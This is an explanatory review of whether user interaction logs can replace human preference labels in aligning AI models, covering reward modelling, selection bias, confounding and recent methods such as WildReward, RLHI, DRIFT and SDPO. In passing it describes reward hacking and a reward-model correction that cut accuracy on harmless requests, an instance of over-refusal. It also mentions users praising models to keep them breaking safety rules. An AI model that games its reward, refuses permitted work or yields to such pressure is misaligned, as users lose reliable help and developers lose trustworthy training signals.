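# Can interaction logs replace human preference labels in aligning AI models?

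## What interaction logs and preference labels are, and how each trains a model

Companies build AI assistants from language models, which learn to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. Prediction alone does not make a model answer questions helpfully or refuse dangerous requests, so developers train it further using a record of which answers people want. That record usually consists of preference labels, which are judgments people give on request, for instance by choosing the better of two responses or by rating one.

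Preference labels cost money and come mostly from paid annotators rather than users. Every assistant in use also produces an interaction log, a record of what users and the system did, including the messages they exchanged, the answers users copied or edited, and the reactions they left. A passive signal is anything in that log that developers treat as evidence of preference, even though nobody asked the user for a judgment. A company with many users has far more passive signals than labels, and they come from the people the product is for. Researchers disagree about whether these signals can replace labels, partly over statistics and partly over what a click or a "thanks" means.

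### From judgments to a trained assistant

The standard way to use labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect human judgments of responses, train a model to predict those judgments, and then train the assistant to produce responses that model rates highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known version, which OpenAI used to train InstructGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

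OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. They first wrote example answers, which the developers trained GPT-3 to imitate. They then gave their preferences by ranking four to nine responses to the same prompt (the text a user types). A ranking of four responses yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, and in each pair one response is preferred to the other.

From these pairs the developers fitted a reward model, a separate neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the score. The link between choices and scores is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

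P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1, and the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that an annotator will pick A. Training adjusts the network to reduce a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the annotator's actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if the annotator picked B, in which case the adjustment moves the two scores closer together. Scores of 102 and 101 would have given the same probability, because their difference is also 1. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that comparisons determine scores only up to a constant. A score is therefore meaningful only relative to another score for the same prompt.

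In the last step, the reward model replaces the annotators. The assistant being trained, called the policy, writes a response to a prompt, and the reward model scores it. A reinforcement learning algorithm then changes the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted a penalty that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the model it started as. Without a constraint like this, the policy can learn to produce poor responses that score well, which is called reward hacking.

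Logs rarely fit this scheme because they seldom contain two responses to the same prompt. They record one response and whether some event followed it. Developers use such data to train a binary classifier, which estimates the probability p that the event follows. The penalty is −log p if the event happened and −log(1 − p) if it did not. If p is 0.1, the penalty is 2.30 when the event happens and 0.11 when it does not. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a reward model of this kind at Meta. The event was a heart emoji on a chatbot's message. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one, so they oversampled messages with hearts until these made up 10% of the one million training examples.

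In a preference pair, both responses answer the same prompt and have the same judge, so a prompt that makes every answer look good raises both scores and doesn't affect the difference between them. The prompt can still affect which response wins, because the best length for a summary differs from the best length for a story. A classifier of single events lacks even this partial protection. Han and colleagues observed that hearts cluster in companionable chat, recommendations and personal writing, so a classifier that gives high scores to anything in those genres will predict hearts rather well, whether or not the responses are good of their kind.

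### What users leave in a log

Some signals are reactions that users volunteer, such as a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. These are clearly positive or negative, which is one reason Han and colleagues chose hearts. A missing heart is harder to interpret. The user may have been disappointed by the response, may have been pleased with it and closed the app without reacting, or may not have known that a long press on the message brings up the reactions.

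Other signals come from what people do for their own purposes, such as copying an answer, editing it, regenerating it, continuing the conversation or leaving. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), from the company Chai Research, describes reward-model labels based on whether the user regenerated a response and how long the conversation lasted. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded mouse movements and webcam estimates of gaze from 59 crowd workers. Here too, a lack of response is ambiguous. A user who does not regenerate a response may be satisfied or may not care enough to try again. An unedited draft may have been perfect, or the user may have thrown it away. A user may leave a conversation because they got the right answer or because they gave up.

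Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, put the ambiguity of copying into one line. Let Y\* be 1 if the user is satisfied and T be 1 if the user is disposed to act on it. Then the recorded copy is

Y = Y\* × T

Users copy a reply only if they are satisfied with it and have a use for the copy. A user who doesn't copy a reply may have been dissatisfied, or may have been satisfied but had no use for a copy, and the log doesn't show which. Wang and colleagues add that the likelihood of copying also depends on the type of request, with users copying good answers to factual questions but hardly ever copying replies in open-ended chat.

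Copy rates can be a badly misleading measure of what users like, as an invented example shows. Suppose users like 60% of factual answers and 60% of chat replies, but copy half of the factual answers they like and only 2% of the chat replies they like. The log would show copy rates of 30% and 1.2%, so a classifier trained on copies would score factual answers 25 times higher, though users liked both equally. Users liked about 60% of the uncopied chat replies, almost the same as for all chat replies, so a missing copy there carries almost no information. They liked only 43% of the uncopied factual answers. The distortion in the classifier's scores is an example of selection bias, error that arises because the cases with recorded feedback differ systematically from those without it. The rates of one half and 2% are propensities, here the probability that a satisfied user gives feedback on a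 given kind of response. The calculation also assumes that nobody copies a bad answer, though people surely do sometimes, for example to show a colleague the mistake.

Logs also include the messages users write after an answer, which can contain feedback on it. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2024) sorted this feedback into five types: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error and explaining it, pointing out an error without explaining it, asking for something the answer should have included, and confirming that the answer was good. They found only nine cases of praise in the conversations they annotated by hand. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user turn after the opening prompt in 109 conversations. More than half of these turns contained feedback, nearly all of it negative.

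These messages carry more information than clicks, but at scale another language model has to read them. When Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, it caught 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of its flags were correct. Newer models may well do better, but even a perfect model would find no feedback when the user writes nothing more or moves on to something else. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a user asks for a friendly email to a teammate and then asks for 27 times 4. The paper's method extracts close to zero training signal from such a follow-up, which seems right but leaves the email without a rating.

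### Labels come from a sample too

Annotators have to answer, so missing responses of this sort are rare in preference labels, but the labels still depend on who is selected to write the prompts and judge the outputs. Ouyang and colleagues reported that most of InstructGPT's prompts came from customers who had tried OpenAI's models on a test page. For most of the project, the company admitted customers from a waitlist that it had started with its own employees. The contractors who labeled the outputs had passed a screening test, were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and agreed with one another about 73% of the time. They had to infer each user's intent from the prompt alone.

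The researchers had told contractors to reward humility about what one knows, and they suspected that this was partly why the finished model hedged on simple questions. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, a companion to Lambert's textbook, notes that stated preferences also drift during and after labelling and depend on context and framing. The choice of which responses to compare matters too. Pukdee and colleagues proved that when people's choices do not follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the fitted scores are a compromise in which each pair is weighted by how often it appears in the data.

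So preference labels don't neutrally measure what people want. They differ from logs because developers make most of the choices that shape the sample, and can record or change those choices. In a log, users decide what to ask and whether to react at all.

### Would the pattern survive random assignment?

A log's value depends on whether it predicts what users would do if the company assigned responses to them at random, which is a causal question. It also depends on a separate question, whether that behaviour shows what users would endorse on reflection.

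Suppose a company wants to know whether long answers cause users to copy more. Each request has two potential outcomes: whether the user would copy a long answer and whether they would copy a short one. The effect of length is the difference between these outcomes. But the user sees only one answer, so an analyst can't observe the other outcome and has to estimate it from other people's requests.

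Suppose the log holds 1,000 requests from programmers and 1,000 from other users. Programmers copy half of the answers they get and other users copy a tenth, regardless of length. Programmers get long answers 80% of the time, and other users get them 20% of the time. Users therefore copy 420 of the 1,000 long answers and 180 of the 1,000 short ones. Length appears to raise copying by 24 percentage points but has no effect. The whole gap arises because programmers copy more answers and also get more long ones. This is confounding, in which a difference between the compared groups affects the outcome and the analyst mistakes it for the effect under study.

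We can remove the gap by comparing long and short answers only among requests that were equally likely to get a long answer, given what the log records about them. This probability is also a propensity, but of treatment rather than feedback. It is 0.8 for programmers and 0.2 for other users. In *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, Imbens and Xu (2025) explain the two conditions under which this method works.

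Unconfoundedness means that, once the analyst has accounted for the recorded facts about a request, the length of the answer is as good as random. It fails if something unrecorded affects both the length of the answer and what the user does with it. For example, logs don't record whether users are in a hurry, and those who are may write terse prompts, get short answers, and paste them somewhere without reading them. Analysts cannot test the condition directly, but they can run a placebo test, which looks for an "effect" where none is possible. If long answers today seem to raise the amount a user copied last week, something is confounding the comparison.

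Overlap means that every kind of case had some chance of getting each treatment. If the assistant had always given programmers long answers, the log would contain no short answers to programmers, and any estimate of how they would have reacted to one would be extrapolation.

Both conditions are hard to meet with text. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, imagine medical experts who ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and also like jargon more than other people do. A reward model that ignores expertise will attribute their preference to the jargon alone. These experts judge responses to their own prompts, so preference labels collected this way suffer from confounding too. Overlap is even harder to achieve, because the treatment is an entire text and often at most one person judges a given prompt and response. Analysts therefore have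 to describe texts by a few features, such as length or tone, and hope that these capture what matters. These features tend to be correlated. If questions about work nearly always receive formal answers, it is hard to tell from the data whether users like the formality or the topic.

### Does the behaviour show what users would endorse?

Random assignment would remove all of the confounding above, but it would not resolve the other question, construct validity, which is the degree to which a signal measures what developers think it measures. An experiment could show exactly how many more hearts users give when the tone is cheerful without showing that anyone was better served.

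In one of the two datasets Liu and colleagues studied, many of the prompts behind positive feedback were attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules, and users praised the model to encourage it to continue. The praise was real and correctly recorded, but few people would want an assistant trained to earn more of it. Han and colleagues call hearts a practical proxy and do not claim to optimise satisfaction itself. They warn that their reward model, used alone, would overweight a narrow dimension that is mainly positive tone. Ouyang and colleagues had already noted that a business might want a model that maximises time on its platform, which is not necessarily what its users want.

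Labels have this problem in a milder form, because annotators are at least asked to judge quality. They may still guess wrong about a stranger's purpose, and a quick choice between two answers is not a careful judgment.

### How to measure the error of a log

Researchers in economics, education and medicine faced the causal question long before language models, and they developed a direct check on it called a within-study comparison. They estimate the same effect with a randomised experiment and with observational methods, then measure the gap, using the randomised estimate as the benchmark. The design goes back to Robert LaLonde's 1986 study of a job-training programme. Waddington and colleagues note that it is also called an "internal replication study" or a "design replication study".

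Zurovac, Cook and colleagues (2021), in *Absolute and Relative Bias in Eight Common Observational Study Designs*, define the bias as

bias = (observational estimate − experimental estimate) / standard deviation of the outcome

Dividing by the standard deviation puts studies with different outcomes on one scale. Both estimates must concern the same treated group, outcome and quantity, or the gap between them will reflect other differences as well as bias. For the company with the long answers, the experiment would be an A/B test, in which users randomly get one of two versions of a product. The effect in the test would be near zero, compared with 24 points in the raw log. With an overall copy rate of 30%, the standard deviation is 0.46, so the bias is 0.52 standard deviations. Zurovac and colleagues treat a bias within 0.10 as small enough for practical purposes. In schooling, 0.10 is roughly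 the difference between the median pupil and one at the 54th percentile.

The average over many such comparisons can make a method look more accurate than it is. If half of the observational estimates are far too high and half are far too low, the mean bias can be zero even though no single estimate is usable. Zurovac and colleagues therefore report the spread of the bias as well as its mean.

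## The view that logs can replace labels

Supporters of this view object that labels record the judgments of annotators rather than users. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) at Meta and Johns Hopkins University argue that labelled datasets capture what annotators think in artificial situations, stay fixed while users' needs change, and grow only as fast as the labelling budget allows, whereas new conversations arrive every day. Meta and Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, already train on live users' reactions.

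### Why users might judge better than annotators

People who ask an assistant for help know why they asked, how much they already understand and what they will do with the answer, while annotators see only the prompt. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined annotators' disagreements by hand and found that often the prompt was vague and the two responses interpreted it in different but reasonable ways. Annotators also disagreed about length, layout, technical depth and when to refuse. The person who wrote the prompt could settle most of these disagreements. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024), crowd workers tried to infer other people's preferences in 300 cases, with three workers per case, and were often wrong.

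Averaging over annotators does not help if users want different things. Jin and colleagues had a language model summarise what 5,000 users seemed to want from their conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that is also the main source of data for the four methods below. Any single standard would fail a large minority of these users. About 60% preferred expert-level answers and 24% preferred answers a beginner could follow. On length, 50% wanted expansive answers and 36% wanted concise ones.

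Supporters add that a reply can carry more information than a label. A user who complains that they asked for Python and got C++ has identified both the error and the fix, while a preference label only records which of two answers was preferred. GPT-4o classified 26.5% of all user messages in WildChat as messages that retried an earlier request and gave feedback, and only 1.25% as praise. According to *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 1–3% of users leave explicit feedback such as a thumbs-up. Wordless behaviour can also help. Chang and colleagues' reward model reached 64% accuracy with mouse and gaze data, compared with 55% for a model that used only the text.

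Users who know what they want may still not know whether they got it. In one test in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022), people solved crosswords with a model's help. They rated OpenAI's TextDavinci as more helpful than the other models, yet it significantly improved their accuracy on only one of five puzzles, and on another they did worse with it. The researchers suspected that fluent misinformation was the reason.

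In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had a small model work through tasks by day and trained it each night on the attempts that a second model judged successful from the simulated user's reaction alone. In a customer-service test, the customers could not see whether the agent had completed their task. The second model read their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it selected for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. In a shopping test, where users did know the outcome, four of five runs of the best version stayed close for two weeks to a model trained on true outcomes. By day 60, the best version had fallen to the level of a model that judged itself. Fresh data alone therefore does not keep a model improving, at least for models this small. The argument from the user's position is strong for tone, length and scope, but weak for facts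 the user cannot check.

### Turning replies into scores: WildReward

*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model on WildChat without preference pairs. It used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to classify the message each user sent after a response. In a first sample of 10,000 messages, 82% contained no verdict, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. For the full dataset, gpt-oss-120b sorted messages into five levels: rejection, correction, unclear, engaged follow-up and clear satisfaction.

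Peng and colleagues then relabelled an unclear message as positive if it closely resembled a positive message within two turns of it, which added about 12,310 examples. They also used gpt-oss-120b to look for users who complained about a justified refusal, and corrected about 572 of these cases. After discarding the remaining unclear messages, they had 186,000 examples, each with a conversation, a response and a label y from 1 (rejection) to 4 (clear satisfaction).

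These labels have an order but no known distances. A correction is worse than an engaged follow-up, but nobody can say by how much. Ordinal regression handles this by asking three yes-or-no questions about each response: is y above 1, above 2, above 3? The model estimates a probability for each, and training adds up the three penalties, each calculated like the classifier penalty described earlier. The score is

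R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. The penalty is 0.72 if the true label is 3 and 3.32 if it is 1. Unlike Bradley-Terry scores, these have a fixed scale, so a developer can compare them across prompts. But like any classifier of single responses, WildReward can give lower scores to every answer to the kinds of requests that tend to draw complaints.

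Peng and colleagues compared WildReward with eight reward models from 2024, most of them trained on large sets of preference pairs. The benchmarks mostly present a better and a worse response to the same prompt and count how often the model scores the better one higher. Their table omits a more informative comparison, the reward models from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Those models were trained on 26 million preference pairs, most of which language models had labelled or filtered, guided by human labels. One of them starts from Qwen3-8B, the same model family and size as the larger WildReward.

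| Accuracy (%) | RewardBench | RM-Bench (mean of three levels) | PPE, human preference | PPE, correctness | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildReward-8B | 86.0 | 77.2 | 62.5 | 65.6 | 66.0 |
| Best of the eight 2024 models | 95.1 | 75.4 | 64.6 | 64.4 | 70.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-8B | 93.7 | 82.6 | 70.6 | 75.1 | 73.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-0.6B | 85.2 | 74.4 | 65.3 | 68.3 | 67.6 |

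WildReward beats the older models, from 2024, on PPE's test of correctness and on RM-Bench, which includes pairs designed to detect whether a reward model favours style over substance. On PPE's measure of real human preferences, where one might expect users' reactions to help most, four of the eight older models beat it. The Skywork model of the same size beats it on all five measures, and a Skywork model with less than a tenth of its parameters beats it on three. Neither comparison isolates the value of logs, because the older models start from older language models and the Skywork models were trained on about 140 times as many examples. Isolating it would require training the same starting model on equal numbers of labels and log entries.

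Peng and colleagues also used WildReward to train an assistant, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains on pairs and needs no separate reward model for the training step itself. DPO treats

β × log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

as the score of response y to prompt x. Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, π_ref(y|x) is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, and β is a constant. DPO puts the scores of the chosen and rejected responses into the Bradley-Terry formula and reduces the same penalty as before. If β is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 5 and lowered that of the rejected one by 5, the scores differ by 1, and the formula again gives 0.73.

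For each of 20,000 prompts, the assistant wrote eight responses, and WildReward picked the best and worst as a pair. The assistant's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6 with WildReward's pairs, and to 60.4 with pairs picked by ArmoRM, one of the 2024 reward models. The largest gains came on two benchmarks that GPT-4o-mini judged, but scores also rose where answers can be checked. They rose from 83.6% to 87.9% on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, and from 78.7% to 82.1% on IFEval, which tests whether a response follows instructions such as a word limit.

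### Turning replies into better answers: RLHI and DRIFT

Reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI), the method of Jin and colleagues, uses the words of a user's reply, whereas a reward model reduces the reply to a number. When a user repeats a request and adds feedback, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct uses the feedback to revise the earlier answer. The revision becomes the chosen response in a DPO pair, and the earlier answer becomes the rejected one. The prompt includes a summary of the user's preferences, which a language model writes from their past conversations, so the assistant learns to use such summaries.

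The pairs are less natural than they sound, because the users never saw the rejected responses. Jin and colleagues did not want to train Llama on ChatGPT's outputs, so they kept only the users' messages and had Llama reconstruct the assistant's side. The complaints in the logs are about ChatGPT's original answers.

RLHI's second variant covers requests that drew no feedback. Llama generates 64 responses to each, and the reward model Athene-RM-8B selects the best and worst, taking the user's summary into account. The logs supply the prompts and summaries, but the judgments come from one of the eight conventional reward models in Peng and colleagues' comparison.

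To evaluate the results, Jin and colleagues took conversations from 100 WildChat users and had o3, an OpenAI model, judge whether each user would prefer the new response or ChatGPT's original. The first column below shows these results. For the other two columns, GPT-4 Turbo judged responses to standard prompts, and the AlpacaEval figures correct for its bias toward long answers. Jin and colleagues' comparison is the most informative of the four papers' because it includes baselines that leave out the user's feedback or the user's summary.

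| | WildChat users, win rate (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate (%) | Arena-Hard, score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| New answers written without feedback | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Answers revised with feedback | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| Reward model without user summary | 47.9 | 77.0 | 64.4 |
| Reward model with user summary | 51.3 | 77.9 | 64.3 |

About 70% of the gain on WildChat users' requests came without any feedback. Feedback added another 5.7 points there and almost nothing on the standard prompts. Jin and colleagues report that their 77.9% on AlpacaEval is higher than any RLHF method on its leaderboard, but the same reward model gave a score less than a point lower with no information about users. The logs did help the assistant tailor its responses to individual users. When the assistant also had a summary of the user at test time, training with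 feedback raised its win rate on personalisation from 54.6% to 62.5%.

In a human evaluation, ten participants compared 50 responses each and preferred the two RLHI models to the original Llama 73% and 74% of the time. They did not compare the RLHI models with the baselines that lack feedback, so the result cannot show how much the feedback helped. The participants were also judging on behalf of other people, which is what supporters of logs object to in annotators.

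DRIFT, which Wang, Li and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, relies on users complaining more often than they praise. Its data come from *WildFeedback* (2024), for which GPT-4 used 18 criteria to find satisfaction and dissatisfaction in WildChat. Among 88,920 conversations, about 12% contained dissatisfaction and 5% satisfaction. In 491 cases, a user complained about an answer and then liked the revised one, so the two answers form a preference pair. Wang and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on these 491 pairs. They then used each answer that had drawn a complaint as the rejected response, had the current model write the chosen response without anyone checking that it was better, and ran DPO. They repeated this process with each updated model.

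Liu, Zhang and Choi had mixed results with similar data, but DRIFT improved both the 7B and 14B models. WildBench uses a language model to grade answers to hard user requests. After two rounds of training on all the complaints, the 7B model's WildBench score rose from 48.7 to 51.7, and the 14B model's rose from 55.1 to 58.3. One baseline, SPIN, instead used answers that had satisfied users as the chosen responses. It lowered the 7B model's score to 37.9, probably because those answers came from older models and SPIN taught a newer model to imitate them.

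This raises the possibility that DRIFT itself works by teaching a model to prefer its own writing to an older model's, whether or not anyone complained. Wang and colleagues' other experiments fit this explanation. Hiding the complaint from the model as it wrote the new answer lowered the 7B model's WildBench score by less than a point. Replacing the complaints with rejected answers from UltraFeedback, a dataset that GPT-4 had scored, gave 50.3 for the 7B model and 59.3 for the 14B model, about as good as the real complaints. A control that used answers nobody had complained about would show how much the dissatisfaction matters, but the paper doesn't include one.

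Longer responses account for some of the improvement too. The 14B model's WildBench responses grew by 22%, from about 3,700 characters to 4,500. Its raw win rate on AlpacaEval rose by 8.7 points over the two rounds, but by only 1.4 after correction for length. That is less than the 2.2 points it had gained from just the 491 pairs in which the same user rejected one answer and accepted the next. Those pairs may be the best material in the dataset.

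### Learning from hindsight: SDPO

Self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, does without a reward model, a rewrite and a chosen response. It relies on the fact that a language model often does better once it has seen the user's complaint. The researchers show the model the original prompt together with the user's next message o, and ask how probable each word of the old answer would now be. For the i-th token (a word or part of a word), the training signal is

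A_i = log( π(y_i | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(y_i | x, earlier tokens) )

Suppose a user asks for YES or NO, gets "YES, water is wet", and objects that they wanted one word. If the comma's probability was 0.6 before the objection and 0.06 after it, its signal is log 0.1, or −2.3, and training makes the model less likely to continue past "YES". The probability of "YES" itself stays the same or rises. A single complaint can therefore correct one part of an answer without penalizing the rest, which a label on the whole answer cannot do.

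The researchers also offer a theoretical argument that SDPO maximises what the user values. If the model updates on the user's reply by Bayes' rule, the signal for a whole answer equals log(p(o|x,y) / p(o|x)), which measures how much more likely the answer made the reply. If users also choose their replies with probabilities that rise exponentially with the value of what follows, the average signal equals the user's reward for the answer minus a normalising term. The researchers call both assumptions idealised. The second seems especially doubtful for people who write whatever comes to mind or thank an assistant out of politeness.

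The researchers trained four models on 14,000 WildFeedback conversations. Qwen3-8B improved on all five measures, with its length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate rising from 49.3% to 51.9% and its IFEval score from 83.9% to 85.0%. Qwen3-4B, the model they had used to choose the learning rate, gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on hard mathematics and coding prompts. The paper compared SDPO only with each model before training and with ordinary imitation of the logged answers, which cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval win rate to 18.9%. It therefore does not show whether SDPO beats a reward model or DPO on the same data.

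In another experiment, Qwen3-4B learned a simulated user's preferred style. After 50 interactions, it won 85% of comparisons with its original version. When the user's preference reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. Qwen3-8B both simulated the user and judged the results, so the experiment shows that the method can follow a consistent signal, which real users may not give.

### Where labels come back in

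None of the four methods collects new preference labels, but all of them use models already trained on such labels. This matters most where a model interprets the log. Peng and colleagues told gpt-oss-120b to go by the user's message, but when the message was unclear, their instructions let it assess the answer itself and label a good one positive and a poor one negative. They do not report how many of the 186,000 labels were produced this way. They found little noise in a sample of 100. Kongsilp gave reactions from the same dataset to another model, Qwen3-32B, which classified about half of them as unclear.

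A few deliberate judgments greatly improved how WildReward scored refusals. Users who wanted something dangerous disliked being refused, so a reward model trained on their reactions learned to score refusals too low. Those reactions could not have corrected the error because they caused it. The 572 corrections, which changed 0.3% of the data, raised the share of test pairs in which the 4B version scored a justified refusal above a harmful answer from 28.5% to 90.4%. They also lowered its accuracy on harmless requests from 97.0% to 72.0%.

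Filtering mattered as much for RLHI. Jin and colleagues used Athene-RM-8B, a reward model trained on preference labels, to drop any revision that scored below the original and to remove other doubtful pairs. With these filters, revision with feedback gained 23.4 points on WildChat users' requests and 17.7 on the standard benchmarks, compared with 2.5 and 3.3 without them. Most of the improvement therefore depended on the label-trained model, even though this variant was designed to learn from users' words.

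DRIFT's dependence on human preference labels is less obvious. Its criteria for dissatisfaction came from conversations with thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks, which count as log data if users volunteered them. But DRIFT relied on GPT-4, which OpenAI had tuned on human preferences, to turn the marks into criteria and apply them.

The evaluations reintroduce labels, because GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini or o3 judged most of the headline gains. These judges can favor the same kinds of responses as the models that read and filtered the logs, and so reward a method for matching those preferences. One test also used human judgment directly. To check whether scores are comparable across prompts, Peng and colleagues assembled 948 responses with positive or negative feedback. Two of them removed every complaint that either considered a matter of personal preference, although personal preference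 is supposed to be what makes users better judges than annotators.

Some results still hold up. Peng and colleagues and Jin and colleagues each compared equal-sized datasets drawn from many users and from few, and both found that more users gave better models. The same label-trained models processed both datasets, so they cannot explain the difference. RLHI's gain in personal fit also holds up because its baseline used the same pipeline without the feedback, although the judge was still o3. SDPO helped slightly on 14,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations, which no model selected or graded. Qwen3-8B gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval and 0.6 on IFEval, but lost 0.6 on hard mathematics and coding.

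Qwen3-8B had been extensively tuned before it was trained on any of these conversations, as had almost every model in the four papers. Replacing labels would mean starting from a model without preference training, and only the SDPO experiments included one. That model, Olmo3-7B-SFT, had learned to imitate example answers but had not yet been through DPO. SDPO raised its AlpacaEval win rate from 34.3% to 35.2%. The version that Olmo's developers trained further with DPO scored 50.4%, and SDPO raised that to 51.8%. The gap between SDPO alone and DPO alone is only a rough guide to how much human labels contribute, because the two kinds of training differed in data and scale, and preference pairs can come from AI models as well as people. In this experiment, logs added a little to preference training but came nowhere near replacing it.

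## The view that deliberate labels remain necessary

People who want to keep preference labels make four claims about logs. Few users react to answers, and those who do are unusual. Quick behaviour differs from what people would choose on reflection. Users cannot see some faults, such as a false fact or a security hole in code. Some answers also harm people who never see the conversation. There is evidence for all four claims, but collecting labels solves only some of these problems.

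### Few users react, and they are unusual

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analyzed logs of about 36,000 turns between 372 Google developers and Cider Chat, an internal coding assistant. The developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on only 0.6% of turns. A language model then classified the tone of each message that followed an answer. It classified about 8% of turns as positive or negative, mostly negative, and its classifications matched those of human readers 75% of the time.

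Scarcity alone is a small problem for a large company, because a million turns would still yield 6,000 ratings at a rate of 0.6%. Selection bias is a worse problem. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) describes such ratings as missing not at random, meaning that the chance of a rating depends on how good the answer was. It cites a deployed assistant whose share of good answers was 34% based on user ratings, against a corrected estimate of 83%. In the paper's own simulation, which treated GPT-4's scores as the truth, the average rating was off by 25 to 43 percentage points.

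An invented example shows how gaps this large arise. Suppose 80% of answers satisfy the user, satisfied users give a thumbs-up 0.2% of the time, and dissatisfied users give a thumbs-down 2% of the time. Then 100,000 answers yield 160 thumbs-up and 400 thumbs-down, so only 29% of the ratings are positive.

This doesn't necessarily ruin a reward model, which only has to rank answers. If dissatisfied users are always ten times as likely to react as satisfied ones, better answers still get a larger share of thumbs-up. The ranking can fail when that ratio varies between types of conversation. Suppose casual chat satisfies only 60% of users, but satisfied and dissatisfied users react to it equally often. Chat would then get 60% positive ratings, about twice the share of the better answers above.

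### Learning from complaints

Written feedback is more common than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, but it comes from an unusual group. Liu and colleagues annotated conversations from two datasets, WildChat and LMSYS, the second of which comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. In LMSYS, 43 of 74 second messages contained feedback, as did 24 of the 25 messages from the fifth onwards. In WildChat, the figures were 30 of 34 and 85 of 86. Users who got what they wanted have often left by the fifth message, so long conversations probably overrepresent people who are still trying to get a good answer.

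Praise also followed different kinds of prompts in the two datasets. In WildChat, the prompts that led to praise were better than average, perhaps because users were praising good answers to specific, demanding requests. In LMSYS, they were worse than average, and many were the attempts to break safety rules described earlier. A reward model trained on praise would therefore learn to favor different responses depending on the dataset.

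Liu and colleagues focused on complaints instead. They gave GPT-4o-mini whole conversations and some worked examples, and had it label each user message as praise, one of four kinds of negative feedback, or neither. It chose the right label 49% of the time. For prompts that had drawn complaints, GPT-4o-mini then wrote two new answers, one from the prompt alone and one after reading the old answer and the complaint. The researchers trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate 20,000 answers of one kind or the other. Since the same model wrote both kinds, the comparison isolates what the content of the complaint adds.

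GPT-4 graded the trained models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-turn questions that people wrote for the purpose, and on 500 of WildBench's longer questions from real users. These are the results for WildChat data:

| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Old answers, marked as praised or criticised | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
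| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to prompts that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers written with the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the content of complaints raised both models' scores on MT-Bench but lowered them on WildBench, where Vicuna scored worse than it had before training. With LMSYS data, the MT-Bench gain shrank to 0.15 for Vicuna and disappeared for Mistral, and both models' WildBench scores still fell.

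Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations. WildBench may be too hard for this training to help, or its requests may already state clearly what the user wants, so that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes follows those requests less closely. The second explanation seems more likely, because difficulty could explain the lack of a gain but probably not a loss of 20 points. An answer written with the user's complaint in view contains things the original prompt never asked for, and a model that imitates such answers may learn to add unrequested things.

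Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the AI judges. They had Gemini 3 Flash plant errors in good answers to 500 hard prompts, making four faulty versions of each answer. In one example, the model removed the condition from a database command, so that the command deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. Gemini 3 Flash and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then both revised the faulty answers with and without feedback about the error. Qwen3-8B fixed 78% with feedback and 43% without, while Gemini 3 Flash fixed 96% with feedback and 86% without.

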